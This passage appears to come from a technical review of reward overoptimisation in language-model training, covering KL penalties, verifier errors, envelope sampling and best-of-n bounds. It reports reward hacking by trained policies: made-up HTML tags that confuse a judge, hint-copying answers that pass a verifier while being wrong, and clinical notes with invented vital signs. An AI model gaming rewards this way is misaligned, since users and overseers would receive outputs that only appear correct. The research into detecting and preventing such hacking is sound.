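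| GSM8K, judge model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, judge model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The value of a KL penalty depended on the proxy. With the rule, which is hard to exploit, the penalty did not help the larger policy and lowered the smaller one's score by eight points. This is consistent with some developers, including those of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, dropping the penalty when they use rule-based rewards. With the judge model, training the 1.5B policy without a penalty reduced its accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Unregularised policies learned to add unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags that confused the judge.

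Gradient regularisation did best in every row, though some margins are small and the 1.5B mathematics results have no reported spread across seeds. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5B AlpacaFarm experiment with other reward models, and with the most accurate of these, resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation.

These results also come from partly trained policies. The AlpacaFarm runs lasted 500 or 1,000 updates, and the researchers stopped them early based on the training win rate. With no KL penalty, the exact optimum is the zero-temperature limit of the Gibbs policy.

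### The size and the direction of a policy change

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, argue that a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. They consider a verifier that gives a reward of 1 to all correct responses and to some wrong ones, which they call hacks, and a reward of 0 to all other responses.

The limit on distance is easy to derive. Suppose training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate minus λ times KL. This objective never falls, so if acceptance starts at p₀, the KL divergence can never exceed (1 − p₀)/λ. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a hack can then change by at most

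√((1 − p₀)/(2λ)).

With p₀ = 0.6, the limit is 0.45 at λ = 1. When λ is below 0.2, the limit exceeds 1 and no longer rules anything out.

The claim about direction follows from a symmetry. Swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" among the accepted responses doesn't change the verifier's rewards or anything else computed during training, including the KL penalty. An update that makes hacks rarer under the original labelling therefore makes correct responses rarer under the swapped one. So no method that uses only the policy and the verifier can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses under every possible labelling. A penalty may still work well on a particular task.

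Moya and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 0.5B Qwen2 model that replaced digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. They first trained the model on 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

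An exact Gibbs policy could not have done this. The verifier gives the same reward to correct responses and to hacks, so the Gibbs policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Correctness on each prompt therefore rises with t. For a reference policy with the proportions of the training mixture, correctness would rise from 30% towards 50%.

At the exact optimum, the KL penalty preserves the reference policy's ratio of correct responses to hacks, but the penalty for departing from that ratio is small. If the reference policy produces 30% correct responses and 30% hacks, a policy that produces only hacks, in their original proportions, is log(1/0.3) = 1.20 nats from it, while an even mix of the two is log(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats away. Both policies earn full reward, so the penalised objective is only 0.69λ higher for the mix, or 0.007 at λ = 0.01.

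Gradient training can easily override such a small preference. For a softmax policy with one response of each kind and no penalty, Moya and colleagues show that the log odds of a hack against a correct response change at the rate

(1 − p)(p_H − p_G),

where p is the acceptance rate and p_H and p_G are the probabilities of the hack and the correct response. Whichever is more common gains on the other, although their rewards are equal. In a neural network, a shortcut such as copying the hint can gain further because many prompts share it.

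Gradient regularisation has the same limitation, since it depends only on the verifier. In a small simulated problem, Moya and colleagues set the regularisation weight γ to 0, 1, 4 and 16 and recorded how often an update reduced hacks without reducing correct responses. Under one labelling, this never happened at the three lower weights and happened less than 25% of the time at γ = 16. With the labels swapped, it always happened at γ = 0, happened more than half the time at γ = 1, and never happened at γ = 4 or 16. The best weight therefore depended on information that the verifier did not provide.

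They remedy this by checking some accepted answers for correctness. They then apply a correction that lowers the probability of the hacks they find, after removing any component of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked each with a probability of one quarter.

### Envelope sampling

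A developer who needs extra labels has to choose which responses to label. The earlier trivia experiment of Dandapanthula and colleagues showed that responses from the original model can be a poor choice, because they rarely include the errors that optimisation will exploit. Their alternative, envelope sampling, starts from a set of rewards close to the current proxy. Each reward in the set has its own Gibbs policy at tilt strength t. The envelope of a response is the highest probability that any of these policies assigns to it. The method samples responses in proportion to their envelopes.

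By a classical theorem of Shtarkov, no other sampling distribution has a smaller worst-case ratio between the probability of a response under one of these policies and its probability of being sampled. If Z_F is the sum of all the envelopes, the regularised gap after correcting the proxy is at most

(t/2) · Z_F · Var(remaining error),

with the variance taken over envelope samples. The guarantee holds if the set is convex and contains both the true reward and the corrected proxy, which a developer usually cannot verify.

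For the set they use, the envelope has a simple formula. The set contains every reward that differs from the proxy by a correction with a standard deviation of at most M under the proxy's Gibbs policy and a range of at most S. If that policy gives a response probability q, its envelope is

q/(q + (1 − q) exp(−tσ_q)), where σ_q is the smaller of M/√(q(1 − q)) and S.

The trivia test used t = 4, M = 1.5 and S = 3, which gives a response with q = 3% an envelope of 0.9998. With only two permitted answers, the method therefore samples both about equally often, however unlikely one of them is. For open-ended text, Z_F can be as large as exp(tS), about 163,000 here, which would make the guarantee very weak.

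Dandapanthula and colleagues also analysed a case with one good response and K equally likely bad ones, whose total probability under the reference policy is ε. The proxy overrates every bad response, and each label corrects the proxy's score only for the response labelled. Under strong optimisation, envelope sampling needs on the order of K log K labels, and no other sampling distribution can do substantially better. Sampling from the reference policy takes about 1/ε times as many. In the trivia test, collecting all 116 possible labels took about 450 envelope draws but more than 14,000 draws from the original model.

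That test includes the only sweep here that computed the Gibbs policy exactly at every tilt strength. The original model's error rate was 3.1%. The table gives error rates after optimisation, with 64 labelled draws in the last two columns.

| t | λ | No labels | Labels from the original model | Labels from the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
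| 4 | 0.25 | 37.7% | 37.4% | 20.3% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 89.5% | 87.3% | 47.3% |

Without labels, the error rate grew at every step. With only two answers per question, no single question could show a rise followed by a fall. At 64 draws, envelope labels roughly halved the error rate at the two highest tilt strengths, but it remained far above the original model's.

A second test used realistic text but did not compute the Gibbs policy. A 4B model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and an 8B judge scored them for completeness. The judge rewarded notes that listed vital signs, even invented ones. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the true reward, a quality score from 0 to 1. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. The researchers then trained the note-writing model with DPO at a fixed penalty weight.

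| DPO updates | Quality, original-model labels | Quality, envelope labels | Notes with three or more invented vital signs, original-model labels | The same, envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 32 | 0.663 | 0.659 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.589 | 0.666 | 15.1% | 2.1% |
| 128 | 0.563 | 0.658 | 19.8% | 1.0% |

With labels from the original model, quality fell after 32 updates while the original judge's completeness score kept rising. The penalty weight was constant, so the decline came from longer training. After 128 updates, envelope labels gave a quality advantage of 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. Quality barely rose above its starting level, so the main benefit was preventing a decline.

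The clinical test is weaker evidence for the envelope formula than for labelling optimised responses. The researchers drew candidate notes from a model already trained against the judge and set S so that the sampler would accept 80% of them. At that rate, the distribution of accepted notes differs from that of the optimised model's own notes by at most 0.2 in total variation. Most of the improvement may therefore come from labelling what the optimised model writes, and less from the extra weight the envelope gives to rare notes.

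## Bounds and measured curves on one scale

Experimenters plot true reward against KL, while the theorems bound its loss in terms of n, λ or a penalty weight. Putting both on a KL scale shows how much faster the worst-case bounds grow than the measured losses, and what kind of reward error would explain the difference.

### Converting between n, KL and temperature

For best-of-n without ties, KL = log n − 1 + 1/n. Inverting this for large n gives

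n ≈ exp(KL + 1),

which is too high by only about 1.

Ties make the KL formula an overestimate. For that case, Beirami and colleagues give another upper bound, the average over returned responses of

log([1 − (1 − p)^n]/p),

where p is the reference probability of the returned response. In the earlier example with two equally likely outputs, this bound gives the true value, log 2, at large n. For very rare responses it is about one nat too high, so the usual formula is better there.

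No single formula converts the temperature λ to KL divergence, because the KL of a Gibbs policy depends on how the proxy scores are distributed. If the scores are normal with standard deviation τ under the reference policy, KL = τ²/(2λ²), so λ = τ/√(2 KL). If they are percentiles between 0 and 1, KL ≈ log(1/λ) − 1 at low temperature. The table gives the λ at which a Gibbs policy has the same KL as best-of-n.

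| n | KL (nats) | λ, normal scores (multiples of τ) | λ, percentile scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.22 | 0.00002 |

Cutting λ tenfold multiplies KL by 100 for normally distributed scores, but adds only 2.3 nats for percentile scores at low temperature. λ is therefore a poor measure of the strength of optimisation unless one also knows the distribution of the scores.

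### An exponential bound and a linear measurement

The error term in the best-of-n bound of Huang and colleagues is ε√n, where ε is the proxy's root mean squared error. In terms of KL, this is about 1.65 ε exp(KL/2). The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-n measurements has a loss term of β KL. Increasing KL from 5 to 10 nats doubles the fitted loss term and multiplies the bound's error term by about 12.

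At n = 60,000, the largest n in the 2022 experiments, the error term is 245ε. The term has a constant of 1 in the detailed lemma behind the theorem. When ε√n is at most 1, the worst-case construction loses at least 0.39 times the error term, or 96ε, so loose constants are not the main reason for the term's size.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, no policy can lose more than R, so the bound is uninformative once KL exceeds 2 log(R/ε) − 1. This threshold is 3.6 nats when ε is R/10 and 8.2 nats when ε is R/100. Gao and colleagues report validation losses instead of ε, and their gold scores have no stated range, so only the growth rates are comparable.

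The bound for the single-direction reward model grows even faster. With label weights, a true reward of −u² and a constant coverage factor, its sampling term is proportional to λ^(−1.375) at low temperature. KL grows only as ½ log(1/λ) in this regime, so the sampling term grows like exp(2.75 KL).

### Why measured losses can be milder

Best-of-n loses about ε√n only if nearly all the squared error falls on roughly the top 1/n of responses by proxy score. Huang and colleagues construct such cases by choosing a different bad response for each n.

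In a fixed problem, one overrated response produces a step in the loss. If its reference probability is p, the chance that best-of-n returns it rises from 10% to 90% as KL increases by about 3 nats, around KL = log(1/p) − 1, and then levels off. For the loss to keep growing like exp(KL/2), the proxy would need to have increasingly rare errors whose size grows as 1/√p.

Much less extreme errors are enough to make the loss grow linearly in KL. For a given response, let u be the fraction of reference responses with a lower proxy score, and define the response's rarity as L = −log(1 − u). The top 1% of responses have a rarity of at least 4.6, and the top 0.1% at least 6.9. Under the reference policy, L is exponentially distributed with mean and standard deviation 1. Mroueh uses the same exponential representation to prove the KL formula for best-of-n.

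Suppose the reward error is ε(L − 1), so that the proxy overrates responses by a further ε each time they become 2.7 times rarer. The root mean squared error is then exactly ε. The largest of n exponential draws averages 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, so the mean error under best-of-n is

ε(1/2 + ... + 1/n) ≈ ε(KL + 0.58).

| n | KL (nats) | Mean error | Mroueh's bound for exponential tails | ε√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
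| 10 | 1.40 | 1.9 ε | 3.1 ε | 3.2 ε |
| 100 | 3.62 | 4.2 ε | 6.3 ε | 10 ε |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.5 ε | 9.3 ε | 32 ε |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 10.6 ε | 14.5 ε | 245 ε |

The mean error is far below ε√n because only 0.2% of the squared error comes from the top 1/60,000 of responses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of reward error and that their bounds may therefore be conservative.

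Mroueh's bound here is ε√(2 KL) + ε KL, which has the same two powers of KL as the fitted best-of-n curve. The mean of a sub-Gaussian error can shift by at most a multiple of √KL, so if the fitted curve held at every KL, the errors would need heavier tails than a normal distribution. Data spanning only ten nats of KL cannot establish this, because a sub-Gaussian error with a large enough σ could also match the curve over that range.

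The best-of-n bound of Aminian and colleagues stays finite as n increases because it uses the largest error on any response, but that error can make the bound very large at every n.

### A quadratic illustration

A simple model produces the fitted best-of-n form exactly for Gibbs policies. It is an illustration and does not describe any measured reward model. Let the proxy score s be standard normal under the reference policy, and let the average true reward of responses with score s be

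a s − b(s² − 1), with a and b positive.

The true reward of individual responses may vary around this average, but that doesn't matter here because Gibbs policies and best-of-n favour responses based only on s.

As before, the Gibbs policy moves the mean of a normal score to t and leaves its variance at 1. The average of s² is then t² + 1, so

value = a t − b t² and KL = t²/2.

With d = √KL, the value is √2 a d − 2b d². This is the form d(α − βd), with α = √2 a and β = 2b. Setting the derivative a − 2bt to zero locates the peak:

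- temperature λ = 2b/a, in standard deviations of the proxy score
- KL = a²/(8b²)
- height a²/(4b)

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, true reward peaks at λ = 1/3 and a KL divergence of 4.5 nats, with a gain of 0.90. It returns to its starting value at λ = 1/6 and 18 nats.

For best-of-n, s is the largest of n standard normal draws. Yu and colleagues use the classical result that its mean is at most √(2 log n) and approaches that value as n grows. A Gibbs policy at the same KL has a mean of √(2 KL), and the two means are similar for large n. The table compares the gains in true reward for the same a and b.

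| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n | Gibbs policy at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Best-of-n peaks at an n of roughly 500, with a gain of 0.99. It does slightly better than the Gibbs policy because its scores vary less, with a variance of about 0.12 at n = 1,000 compared with 1 for the Gibbs policy. A narrower spread of scores helps when the average true reward curves downwards as the score rises.

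### Why the PPO curves have another form

In this model, best-of-n and Gibbs policies give similar curves when plotted against KL. The PPO curves of Gao and colleagues fitted d(α − β log d) instead, but most of their points came from policies still in training, so there is no reason to expect them to follow the Gibbs curve.

Part of the difference could arise because some of the KL in PPO comes from changes unrelated to reward. Suppose that only part of the distance d affects the proxy score, and that this part grows as d^0.7. Substituting it into the quadratic gives a curve that differs from the fitted PPO form by at most 3% of the peak height, from a tenth of the peak distance to the point where the gain returns to zero. The exponent 0.7 comes from matching the two curves, and nobody has measured it. If it is right, changes unrelated to reward account for a growing share of the KL as training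 continues.

Stretching the KL axis cannot fully explain the difference between PPO and best-of-n, because it leaves the height of the peak unchanged. Gao and colleagues found that PPO reached a higher gold score than best-of-n, whereas best-of-n has the higher peak in the illustration. The two methods must therefore also have differed in the quality of their responses at a given proxy score, possibly because PPO updates weights shared by all prompts and so can learn general improvements, while best-of-n only chooses among samples for one prompt.

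### The initial slope and the peak

The covariance of true and proxy reward under the reference policy equals a, the initial slope of the curve. It does not depend on b, because s and s² are uncorrelated for a normal distribution. Measuring the initial slope accurately is therefore not enough for a developer to locate the peak.

If the curve is quadratic, a regression of true reward on s and s² − 1 can estimate b from ordinary responses. Estimating b to the same percentage accuracy as a takes a²/(2b²) times as many labels, a factor equal to four times the KL at the peak. In the example, this factor is 18. If true reward has a variance of 1, a 10% standard error requires about 170 labels for a and 3,100 for b.

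The quadratic assumption is the larger problem. Suppose the average true reward instead rises by 0.6 per unit of s up to some score k, then falls by 0.6 per unit. The value of the Gibbs policy changes with t at the rate

0.6 [1 − 2Φ(t − k)],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so the peak is at t = k. The last column gives the peak temperature that a quadratic fit to unlimited reference data would predict.

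| k | Reference responses above k | Reference covariance | True λ at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | λ predicted by the quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.573 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.598 | 0.33 | 4.5 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.600 | 0.25 | 8.0 | 0.0003 |

The covariance barely changes between k = 3 and k = 4, but the KL at the peak rises from 4.5 to 8 nats. The temperature calculated from the quadratic fit is far too low in every row, because almost all the fit's data come from scores where true reward is still rising.

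Locating the peak therefore requires true scores for responses with high proxy scores. Khalaf and colleagues find the peak by setting a covariance under the optimised policy to zero, and this policy gives high-ranking responses much more weight than the reference policy does. Reweighting m labelled reference responses to match the optimised policy reduces the effective sample size to m/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the optimised policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. In the normal model, the effective size is m/8,100 for the Gibbs policy at t = 3 and m/250 for best-of-500.

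Proxy scores are easy to compute, so a developer can instead generate many responses and label only the highest-scoring ones. About 74,000 responses would yield 100 with a score above 3. Dandapanthula and colleagues cite earlier work that also traces the harm to the high-reward tail, where the original model produces few responses.

More preference data can move the peak to a higher KL. If a stays fixed and the KL at the peak grows as log M, where M is the number of comparisons, then b falls only as 1/√(log M). Raising M from 600 to 300,000, as Aouad and colleagues did, would lower b by about 29% and raise the peak gain by 40%. This calculation combines the illustration with their scaling law, but their theorem itself limits the gain in terms of M and so describes a plateau, not a decline. For the lower bound they use a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the data, so optimising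 it further cannot reduce expected true reward.

### The cases compared

The table uses the terms defined with each result. "Best setting" means that an upper bound has a minimum, which may not be where true reward peaks.

| Case | Control parameter | Error measure | Growth of the loss | Peak predicted? | Needed to locate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues | n | fitted β | β KL | yes, at KL = α²/(4β²) | gold scores at enough values of n to fit α and β |
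| PPO curve of Gao and colleagues | training time | fitted β | (β/2) √KL log KL | yes, at KL = exp(2α/β − 2) | gold scores during training; very sensitive to α/β |
| Best-of-n bound of Huang and colleagues | n | root mean squared error ε | ε√n, about 1.65 ε exp(KL/2) | best setting | ε, reward range and coverage of the target |
| Chi-squared penalty of Huang and colleagues | γ | ε | no growth with n once n is large enough | best setting of γ | ε and coverage of the target |
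| Soft best-of-n bound of Aminian and colleagues | n and t | weighted error ε_t | rises with t towards the largest error | best setting of t in some cases | distribution of errors; coverage under both rewards |
| Sub-Gaussian bound from Mroueh's argument | KL | σ | σ√(2 KL) | no | how errors vary with true reward |
| Single-direction network of Higuchi and colleagues | λ | network and sampling error | λ^(−1.75) and λ^(−1.375) for label weights, a quadratic peak and constant coverage | best setting | coverage at each λ; unspecified constants |
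| Data limit of Aouad and colleagues | KL budget | number of comparisons M | none; the limit on the gain stops rising at KL = log(1 + 2pM) | no, a plateau | M and the fraction p of suitable responses |
| Covariance condition of Khalaf and colleagues | n or t | none | depends on true reward at each proxy rank | yes, if the curve has a single peak | true scores for high-ranking responses |
| Quadratic illustration | λ | b | b/λ², or 2b KL | yes, at λ = 2b/a | a from ordinary responses; b from the upper tail |
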